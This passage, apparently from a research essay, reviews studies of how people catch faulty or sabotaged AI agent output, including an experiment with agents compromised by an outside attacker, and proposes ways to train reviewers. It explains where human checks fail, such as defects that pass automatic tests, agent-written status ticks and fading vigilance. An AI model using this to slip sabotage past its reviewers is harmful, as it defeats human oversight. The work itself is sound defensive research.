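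The agents were following an outsider's instructions and had no goal of their own, so this was not sabotage by the agents. The person checking faces a similar problem, though, because the harm is deliberate and the rest of the work looks normal. Participants did not know the study was about attacks.

A questionnaire on each task asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. A stricter measure also required participants to describe correctly how the attack worked. The figures they highlight are 8.6% for perceiving a risk and 2.7% for the stricter measure.

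The 8.6% and 2.7% figures cover only the 183 participants with the weakest warning, a disclaimer that appeared once at the start. They seem to be shares of tasks. As a share of all 303 participants, 8.6% would be about 26 people, but one of the paper's tables counts 85 who noticed something at least once. The 183 participants did 549 tasks, and if they noticed something in 47 and described the attack correctly in 15, the rates come to 8.6% and 2.7%. Across all participants, the rate of noticing something was 14.1%.

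The looser measure may overstate detection. Nobody worked with an untampered agent, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and some people would probably have found something odd in honest work too. If the false alarm rate were 5%, a detection rate of 8.6% would be only slightly higher. The stricter measure may understate detection, because a person can see that a price is too high, and refuse it, without knowing who raised it or how. The looser measure is a closer fit for the job of approving an agent's work, and the stricter one for auditing it.

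Two other groups saw stronger warnings. One saw a reminder beside each of the agent's responses, and its members noticed something in 20% of tasks. In the other, a dialog box interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and the rate was 25%. The interruption helped most where checking was easy. With cover letters, the rate rose from 6% under the disclaimer to 40%, but with travel plans it only rose from 8% to 15%. The groups may have differed in more than the warning, because the paper's text describes three randomly assigned groups of about 100 people, while its tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60. The dialog box also can't help with sabotage that the software triggering it fails to detect.

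Warnings sometimes backfired. People who got alerts or reminders but still missed the attack often trusted AI more afterward. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

### When experts do worse

Li and colleagues also report what they call the "expert's paradox": participants who worked in IT noticed something odd less often than the others in all three groups. In the disclaimer group, they did so in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. In one scenario, the agent recommended a malicious software package to a programmer. None of the IT professionals noticed anything odd, while 8.1% of the other participants did.

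Li and colleagues' explanation is that experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output and assume it followed a proper process. A developer who sees that the recommended package would do the job may not check further. This resembles fixation, which may also be more common among experts.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Over all three groups, the published percentages correspond to about 44 of 357 tasks (12%) for the IT professionals and 84 of 552 (15%) for the others. Chance could easily produce a gap this size, and the paper reports no statistical test of it. The IT professionals were also not security specialists, and they had no special knowledge of some tasks, such as planning a trip. In the coding tasks, the comparison group probably knew how to program too, because the researchers recommended those tasks only to people with a technical job or more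 than three years of coding experience. The difference was clearer between people with a postgraduate degree, who noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, and everyone else, who did so in 10.7%, but a degree in an unrelated subject is weak evidence of expertise in the task.

A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. People who rated themselves beginners in Python found and fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced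 programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough, but the trend across skill levels was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which fits the suspicion that years of approving agents' work add little skill.

The two results are compatible. A good programmer can see that code breaks a requirement by comparing the two, but has to look up a software package with a plausible name to find out that it's fake. Skill in a task probably helps a reviewer find faults in the work itself more than faults in its sources.

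Radiologists are in a better position than many overseers of agents, because they can look at the same image as the software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On half the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. The researchers first showed everyone five correct examples to build trust in the software.

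The three least experienced readers had less than a year or so in the specialty. Without AI, they were certain in 63% of their ratings of these places that no aneurysm was present. That share fell to 23% when the software had marked the same places. It fell from 60% to 47% for the three moderately experienced readers, which could be chance, and stayed at 63% for the three most experienced. The least experienced readers also found all of the real aneurysms with the software, compared with 69% without it. A company that puts junior reviewers behind an automated monitor might likewise catch more real problems but accept more false alarms.

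Experience does not always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
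|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group resisted it best but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The task may explain part of the difference from the aneurysm study, since it is easier to argue for a neighbouring category on a rating scale than for an aneurysm that isn't there.

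*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with radiology residents, again found that experience protects people against misleading AI output. Such output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did about as well as before. Practice with the same kind of image protected them. The nearest equivalent for an overseer would be experience with the particular code or data that the agent works on.

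### The same mistake under two labels

In all of these experiments people accepted bad work from a machine, but they might have accepted it from a colleague too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a student with four correct answers, who deserved 8, and others saw a student with one, who deserved 2, so the suggested mark was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

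When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points away from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up about 0.3 points (22%) further away, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no clear difference.

The effect is real but small. Teachers would have been 3 points off if they had left the harsh mark alone. Both groups corrected only about half of that error, even though the right answer was easy to work out. People seem to move towards a suggested mark whoever suggests it, and the AI label slightly strengthens this tendency in one direction.

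Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI system seem competent. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether it was harsh or lenient, and gave those ratings after choosing their mark. If the suggestion is right, reviewers of agents might look less closely at results that seem rigorous, such as a long list of rejected job applicants.

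The AI label's effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among the rest. Monash Business School's public summary, *AI blind spot*, presents this as one of the study's most striking findings. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the estimates for some of the groups overlap. The pattern resembles Li and colleagues' experiment, in which postgraduates did worse. But neither study measured how well people knew AI systems and their failures, which is different from feeling at ease with the systems.

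### Suspicion before and after the fact

Li and colleagues conclude that a "security mindset", a habit of healthy scepticism and independent judgment, matters more than technical knowledge. They assessed this mindset in two ways, both of which have problems.

Before the tasks, participants answered a survey about how much they trusted AI, how often they checked its output, and how confident they were of spotting its faults. The 85 people who later noticed a problem had reported slightly less trust than the others (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale). They were also more likely to have had bad experiences with AI or to have heard of them. But participants with low and high initial trust noticed problems almost equally often (8.2% and 8.3%). Their self-reported care and confidence made no difference either.

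For the second measure, participants said after each task what they had mainly relied on to judge the agent's work. Those who chose their own judgment had noticed something in 19.6% of cases, which Li and colleagues describe as 39.5% higher than the overall rate of 14.1%. The rate among those who gave other answers works out at about 11%, so the gap between the two groups is larger. However, a person who has just noticed the agent doing something odd has good reason to say that they relied on their own judgment. The two strongest predictors, a feeling that the agent's output didn't match expectations and low trust in it during the task, have the same weakness. The experiment in which randomly chosen code reviewers were asked to focus on security is better evidence that a reviewer's stance affects what they find.

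Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but fail to act on it. Participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, yet noticed something in only 7.3% of those tasks. But in the published sample questionnaire, the question about severity comes after a sentence revealing the manipulation. The ratings therefore show how serious people found the attack once they knew about it, which may have little to do with how wary they were while working.

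In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, suspicion seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples were small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. One person in their preliminary interviews recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Such alertness may fade before the next hidden problem appears.

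Participants' confidence was almost no help in judging whether they had fixed a silent defect. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they handed over the work with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. These ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call all their work thorough. An employer could therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether they checked a session more carefully than usual than by asking how sure they are. The successful tasks also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

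### When the process looks reasonable

Reviewers of agents spend much of their time reading traces, and the design of a trace affects what they find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The first study, the one in which a participant believed a log entry about a pizza order, also included a task to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

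In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three new kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text justified the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

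The participants who accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable were relying on weak evidence, since the process usually looks just as reasonable when the answer is wrong. An agent that guesses the price of a child's ticket follows the same outline as one that looks it up. Both find the aquarium's website, collect the prices, multiply and subtract. The error is inside a single step, and a flowchart of the steps doesn't show it. A sensible plan should reassure a reviewer only if honest, correct work is more likely to have one than faulty work is. Sabotaged work may be just as likely to have one, since an agent can write a good plan and then depart from it.

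Reading the process did help when the plan was missing a step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which it should have done. Participants also struggled when they saw the result without its context. They went back to the full trace more often with the specification than with the other formats. A reviewer needs the plan to follow the agent's work, but has to check each step individually.

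For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the relevant lines and screenshots in the trace. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this interface and others with a copy of the old one. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but overall accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). People who missed an error were more confident in their wrong verdict with the new interface (g = 0.85).

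The published averages make it possible to work out the counts behind these figures.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

So the new interface didn't help people catch more errors, and the slight gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. With so few participants, the true effects could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the change in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for the change in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

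The extra confidence may have come partly from the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met. The researchers added these ticks by hand but based them on the trace, so a requirement got a tick whenever the trace listed it as met, even if it wasn't. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A display like this would be dangerous for someone looking for sabotage, because it makes the agent's own claims look like an independent check. The ticks would be more useful if they came from records that the agent can't write to.

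### Research that supports the wrong answer

A reviewer who doesn't trust the trace can investigate independently, but this can also strengthen a mistaken belief through confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency in *Confirmation Bias* as a problem for scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to check AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Confirmation bias can reinforce automation bias, because people who start by assuming the machine is right then look for evidence that agrees with it.

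In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

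On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. If they had skipped the research and accepted every answer the model gave, they would have scored 75%.

The list of questions didn't help, perhaps because it came from the system under review. For the 12 questions the model had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions it had marked as high priority, the share was 55%. An agent trying to mislead its reviewer could make even less helpful suggestions. Reviewers should therefore decide what to check before they read the agent's suggestions.

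It is reasonable to grow more confident in an answer after a search turns up nothing against it, as many participants did. One noted that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". How much confidence this justifies depends on how likely the search was to reveal a mistake. Suppose that a model is right 75% of the time and that research never seems to contradict a correct answer. If research would expose 80% of wrong answers, then an answer it doesn't contradict is right 94% of the time. If it would expose only 10% of them, the figure is just 77%. The participants were mostly amateurs reading about surgery and law for 20 minutes, so they were probably closer to the second case. An overseer who has read a trace and found nothing wrong can likewise ask whether that reading would have revealed sabotage if there had been any.

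Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the test of factual knowledge, people sent the model fewer messages when they ended up with the right answer (4.5 on average) than the wrong one (5.6), and they were right most often when they sent none. This casts doubt on what the experiment seemed to show, that people could get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

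This suggests that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never judges the model's arguments. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. The person answers the 30% correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 70%, of which 70% are right, for a total of 79%. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

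The message counts don't prove that this happened, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. In a second test, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full, the number of messages was unrelated to success, and prior knowledge couldn't explain the gains. Still, the reanalysis is a reason to be careful with claims that a person and an AI system check each other well. A reviewer's own knowledge is a safeguard only for the part of the agent's work that it covers.

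In a preliminary experiment with an older model and 192 participants, Recchia and colleagues found that people who could question the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Others who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's own score. The participants were amateurs answering difficult questions, and experts might have gained more from reading arguments for both answers.

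### What was wrong, and what people expected

These experiments differ in what had gone wrong with the work and in how much participants knew about it.

| Experiment | Who took part | What was wrong | What participants knew | Share of cases with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 people recruited online, 39% of them in IT | Deliberate tampering by an outsider | A general warning, but not that attacks would occur | All |
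| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who could program in Python | Defects that the researchers planted | The automatic checks covered only basic functions | One third silent, one third visible |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 employees of a technology firm | An agent's real mistakes | Their job was to judge whether the answer was right | Half |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 106 freelancers | A language model's real mistakes | The model was usually right | A quarter |
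| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | A wrong mark chosen by the researchers | Which of the student's answers were correct | All |
| Kim and colleagues | 9 radiologists | Real false findings by AI software | Five correct examples | Half |

Only Li and colleagues tested deliberate harm, and they set up their attacks in advance, so the agents did not adapt to what a participant seemed to be checking. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study are in some ways closer to what a capable saboteur would write, because they passed every automatic check and broke a requirement that was easy to overlook. But the agent had no reason to defend them, so a participant who asked it the right question could get useful help, whereas a saboteur might lie.

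A general warning was not enough to prevent these failures. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that some answers were wrong. The people who tested the new trace interface had only one job, to find wrong answers, yet they missed 11 of 24. None of the participants were told to look for an agent that was working against them. Such instructions might make people check claims they would otherwise accept, but could also lead them to reject a lot of honest work.

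Bad cases were also far more common in these experiments than sabotage is likely to be in practice, which probably raised the share that participants caught. Most participants had more time and fewer distractions than someone supervising agents during a working day. Several people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study doubted that they would check as carefully outside the laboratory, and one said they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

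## Whether the skill can be taught and kept

Reviewers who reliably catch subtle sabotage are probably scarce, so most companies will have to train them. Research on chicken hatcheries suggests that a skill can sometimes be taught even when experts can't describe it, so training may be possible even if the best reviewers can't explain what they do.

### One minute of instruction

Egg producers want only hens, so workers sort chicks by sex within hours of hatching. They go by a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead, inside the chick's vent. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, and look at each for roughly half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that professionals say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

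In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) looked for a rule behind the skill. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 photographs. When they compared the circled parts, they saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson sketches of the two shapes, and he agreed with the distinction.

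They then asked 36 students and university staff with no experience to sort the same photographs. Half of them spent about a minute reading a one-page sheet that explained where to find the bead and which shape meant which sex. Everyone then sorted the photographs again in a different order.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
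| Five professionals | 72% | no second attempt |

The novices did not become better than professionals at the job. The photographs came from articles published in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can press the bead to see its shape more clearly. The two groups of novices also came from different universities, so the sheet was not randomly assigned. The researchers had worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs they used in the test, which may have made it look more effective than it is.

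Still, the improvement is very large, and the novices' mistakes suggest that they had learned much of what the professionals knew. Before instruction, there was little overlap between the photographs novices found hard and those professionals found hard (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards, the two groups mostly found the same ones hard (0.82).

So even when a skill is "tacit", meaning that experts can't explain it, someone else may still be able to find the rule. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. Reaching their best took years, much of it spent learning very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think the simple rule fails for some of these types, so sexers have to recognise each one separately, and suggest that an album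 of rare types could speed up the learning.

A company could copy the method by asking its best reviewers to mark the lines of a trace that worried them, without asking them to explain why. Someone else could then look for what the marked lines have in common.

### Where one cue is not enough

Chick sexing may be unusually easy to teach, because one feature decides most of the answers. Biederman and Shiffrar give another example, a set of seven tank drawings in which only the Warsaw Pact tanks had turrets with a completely rounded rear, so a reader could tell the two sides apart after one sentence. They warn that rules combining several independent features are extremely hard to learn.

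Reviewers usually have to combine several signs to spot sabotage. A deleted check means little by itself, but it is more suspicious if nobody asked for the deletion, the agent's summary leaves it out, and the check protected something valuable. Unlike a chick, an agent may also avoid any cue that its reviewers are known to use. Chick sexers could settle a disagreement by cutting the chick open and looking at its sex organs, but nobody can settle a dispute about an agent's intentions this way.

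Written criteria may also leave out part of what experienced people respond to. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict human judgments, such as whether a project would accept a proposed code change. Some models used only programs and written criteria, while others also learned directly from the text. Across the software tasks, the criteria failed to capture between 8% and 28% of the preferences that people shared. The study covers which code people prefer, not whether they can detect harm, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the missing part is tacit knowledge. Still, the finding is a reason to treat even a good list of cues for reviewers as incomplete.

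### Comparing notes with a panel

Another way to teach tacit knowledge is to let trainees see how experts reasoned about a particular case. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a method for this that later became known as ShadowBox. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe how it works:

1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario, which stops at several decision points.
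2. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options and writes down the reasons. The question may be what to do, which goal matters most, which cues to watch or what information to seek.
3. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, including a minority view if the experts disagreed.
4. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

The experts answer once, in advance, so any number of people can train without an expert present. The scenarios can come from interviews like those with nurses and fire commanders.

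Hintze tried the method on 29 recently promoted fire officers, who all worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had seen the expert panel's answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, against 73.6 for the 15 who hadn't. He didn't adjust for how well the two groups had done at the start.

Klein and Borders ran two further trials for a US military programme that taught soldiers to deal with civilians without making enemies of them. They first interviewed 41 police officers and military personnel, most of them regarded by colleagues as good at this, and concluded that the good ones treated each encounter as a chance to build trust. The training scenarios were meant to teach this approach. In the first trial, one group of marines saw experts' answers to the scenarios over about three hours of training. Their first choices matched the experts' on 46% of questions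 in the first scenario and 59% in the fourth. A second group worked through the same scenarios without seeing the answers, and matched the experts on 44% of questions in the fourth.

This gain is modest. Each scenario had three or four questions, so an increase of 13 percentage points means the average marine agreed with the experts on about half a question more per scenario. Of the 29 marines who saw the experts' answers, 20 improved and eight got worse. All 29 came from one base, while the comparison group came from two, though results within that group did not differ measurably between the bases. In the second trial, 30 army lieutenants used tablets and took 47 minutes on average. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48% to 58%, but there was no comparison group and everyone did the scenarios in the same order, so the last scenario may have been easier. Both researchers work for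 the company that develops the method.

The choice of panel matters even more. Klein and Borders started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers didn't fit the trust-building frame. This suited a course meant to teach that frame, but it means the score measures agreement with three people chosen for holding a certain view. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how this agreement relates to job performance.

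Training for overseers could avoid part of this problem by using sessions with planted sabotage, because the trainers would know the right answer and could score trainees against it. The panel would then only need to supply the reasoning. Klein and Borders also describe a video version in which trainees click on whatever seems important, then compare the time and place of their clicks with the experts'. The same exercise would work if trainees clicked on lines of a trace.

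### Hiding known threats among real bags

Airports give security screeners practice while they work. A system called threat image projection occasionally inserts the X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes feedback messages that appear when the screener finds the projected threat, misses it, or reports a threat in a bag that has no projected image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark about radar monitors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

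The system also scores screeners, and at many airports European Union rules require those who fall below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners also train away from the checkpoint, because many weapons look unfamiliar in an X-ray image. Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) found large gains in detection from computer training that adapts to each person.

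Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether inserting extra targets helps people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 real displays had a T, and students got no feedback on the real displays. In some rounds, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these as a block in the middle of the round, with a T in half of the displays, while others saw them scattered throughout the round, with a T in every one. Both methods raised the share of real targets that students found.

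False alarms did not rise, and Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity improved. That inference is weak by itself because false alarms were already rare. In a later experiment, seeded targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. If participants had only become more willing to report a target (a shift in criterion), a false alarm rate of 1% would have risen to only about 1.8%, an increase that is hard to detect.

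The eye-tracking data from that experiment are better evidence. With seeded targets, students failed to look at the real target in 12.5% of the displays that had one, down from 17.8%. They were no less likely to look straight at a target and fail to recognise it. They didn't inspect more items before giving up, but seeding seems to have taught them where to look first, because they started with shapes that resembled the target the researchers had seeded most often.

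A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. This would be hard to reproduce for sabotage. The scattered displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach the same share, a company with 1,000 harmless sessions would have to plant about 333 sabotaged ones. Even ten planted sessions would take reviewers' time, but they would let the company measure what its reviewers miss, which it could hardly do with real sabotage.

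### Learning to spot the test

People who know that some threats are fake may learn to recognise the fakes. Airport screeners have said they sometimes notice a projected threat because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. After the researchers corrected for having deliberately included extra missed threats, 34% of the images were unrealistic in some way. In some, a weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. Others showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

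In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers measured how much the flaws in position helped screeners. They gave 83 other screeners a simulated shift with the same images. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The overall effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

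That estimate doesn't cover implausible scenarios, and it can't show whether screeners who look for artificial images pay less attention to real threats. The 2022 paper concludes that scores on projected threats probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. The scores are better for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

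Reviewers might recognize planted sabotage by signs that it was staged. The session might come from an unfamiliar account, refer to a task that doesn't exist, or contain sabotage that is tidier than an agent's usual work. A company could check whether reviewers rely on these signs by also planting harmless sessions made in the same way. If reviewers flagged these more often than ordinary harmless sessions, they would be reacting to the staging, and their hit rate on planted sabotage would be a poor measure of how well they notice real sabotage.

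### Learning from a staged attack

People could also be taught by experiencing an attack by an agent and then being told about it. After the experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they would be more cautious in future. In the two groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of those who had noticed something wrong said yes. Li and colleagues describe staged attacks as an effective way to educate users, and propose a "security flight simulator" in which people can safely make mistakes.

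The experiment didn't test whether anyone became better at noticing attacks, because nobody faced new attacks after the survey. People in these two groups noticed something in only 36 and 45 tasks respectively, so the 90% figure covers at most 81 of the 120 people, and fewer if some noticed more than one attack. The paper's introduction says over 90% of "deceived users" became more cautious, but the figure covers only people who had noticed a problem, and they presumably had the least need to become more cautious.

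Greater caution might not help much, since participants who described themselves as careful did not notice more problems. People who said they had come across AI failures before, or weren't sure, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for those who said they hadn't. This fits the idea that people learn from bad experiences, although careful people may also be more likely to notice failures in the first place.

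People who miss an attack may trust AI more afterwards if nobody tells them about it. This happened often in the experiment, even though all the agents had been compromised. One teacher, who used to think that people should check an AI's work two or three times, decided that this agent's work was fine. Reviewers who miss real sabotage may be misled in the same way. In a staged exercise, the trainer can at least correct the mistake, preferably by showing each person where in the trace they could have caught the problem.

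### Keeping the skill

Neither the chick-sexing study nor the ShadowBox trials tested people again weeks or months later, so they can't show how long the effects of training last. In *Sustaining Situational Assessment in Electrical Network Power Control*, Wiggins, Auton and colleagues (2024) tested 21 experienced controllers of electricity networks in Australia and New Zealand twice, a year apart, using a version of the EXPERTise tasks, which measure cue utilization. Part of the controllers' job is to step in when automation fails, and Wiggins and colleagues worried that long periods of watching would bore the controllers and give them little chance to keep their skills.

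Years of experience explained only 2% of the differences in the controllers' second-year scores. First-year scores explained another 21%, time since formal training 4%, and how exciting the controllers found their job 28%. Wiggins and colleagues suggest that training and more interesting work may help people keep the skill.

The evidence for training is weak, because adding training to the model did not reliably improve the prediction. The link with excitement is stronger, but the controllers rated their jobs in the second year, and being good at a job may make it more exciting. With only 21 people and four predictors, the percentages could easily differ in another sample. The analysis also compares controllers with each other, so it doesn't show whether the group as a whole got worse. For overseers, the analysis mainly gives another reason not to assume that long service keeps people sharp.

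Working with AI may weaken a skill more directly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI software to point out growths in the bowel. When working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

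The study had no comparison centres without AI, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. Three months seems too short for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have searched less actively once they were used to software that pointed out suspicious places. If so, reviewers who rely on an automated monitor could lose the habit of searching long before they lose any knowledge, and the loss would show only in sessions the monitor had failed to flag. A company could check for this by regularly giving reviewers planted cases without the monitor's help.

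Reviewers could also lose knowledge of the system itself. If agents take over building and repairing it, and engineers only approve the results, the engineers' understanding will go out of date as the system changes, even if they forget nothing.

### From known sabotage to new kinds

Training can only use kinds of sabotage that someone has thought of, but a capable agent might do something else. The second experiment by Becker and colleagues bears on this problem. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, both rare, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 seeded targets were of each kind. When all the seeded targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. When a letter made up 20% of the seeded targets, students got better at finding it by about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 when it made up all of them.

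Practice seems to carry over to new examples of a familiar kind. In an earlier experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group, people looked for guns and knives in simulated baggage, and practice helped even though the practice weapons differed from those in the real task. The marines in the ShadowBox trial also improved on a scenario they had not seen before, but all four scenarios taught the same lesson.

Practice on deleted security checks might therefore help reviewers notice other deleted checks, but not a falsified test result. Practice on many kinds of planted sabotage would prepare reviewers for a wider range, but might improve their detection of each kind less. Unlike people searching for letters, reviewers reading a trace can learn methods that don't depend on what the harm looks like. For example, comparing an agent's claims with records it can't edit could expose several kinds of sabotage,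 including some that no trainer had imagined. Experiments would need to test whether people who learn such methods catch unfamiliar sabotage.

The researchers would need sessions with several kinds of sabotage, along with harmless sessions and honest mistakes on similar tasks. A different team should prepare each kind, so that reviewers can't recognise one team's style. The researchers would then assign reviewers at random to two groups. One group would practise spotting all but one kind of sabotage, with feedback. The other would spend the same time finding ordinary bugs, also with feedback, to separate the effect of sabotage training from that of general practice. The researchers should vary the kind they hold back from person to person, in case one is easier to spot.

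Everyone would then review new sessions without feedback, most of them harmless. The researchers would compare the sabotage-trained group with the other group.

| Result in the sabotage-trained group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Catches more of the practised kinds only | Reviewers learned particular cues |
| Catches more of every kind, but also flags more harmless sessions | Reviewers became readier to flag |
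| Catches more of every kind without more false alarms | The skill carries over to new kinds |

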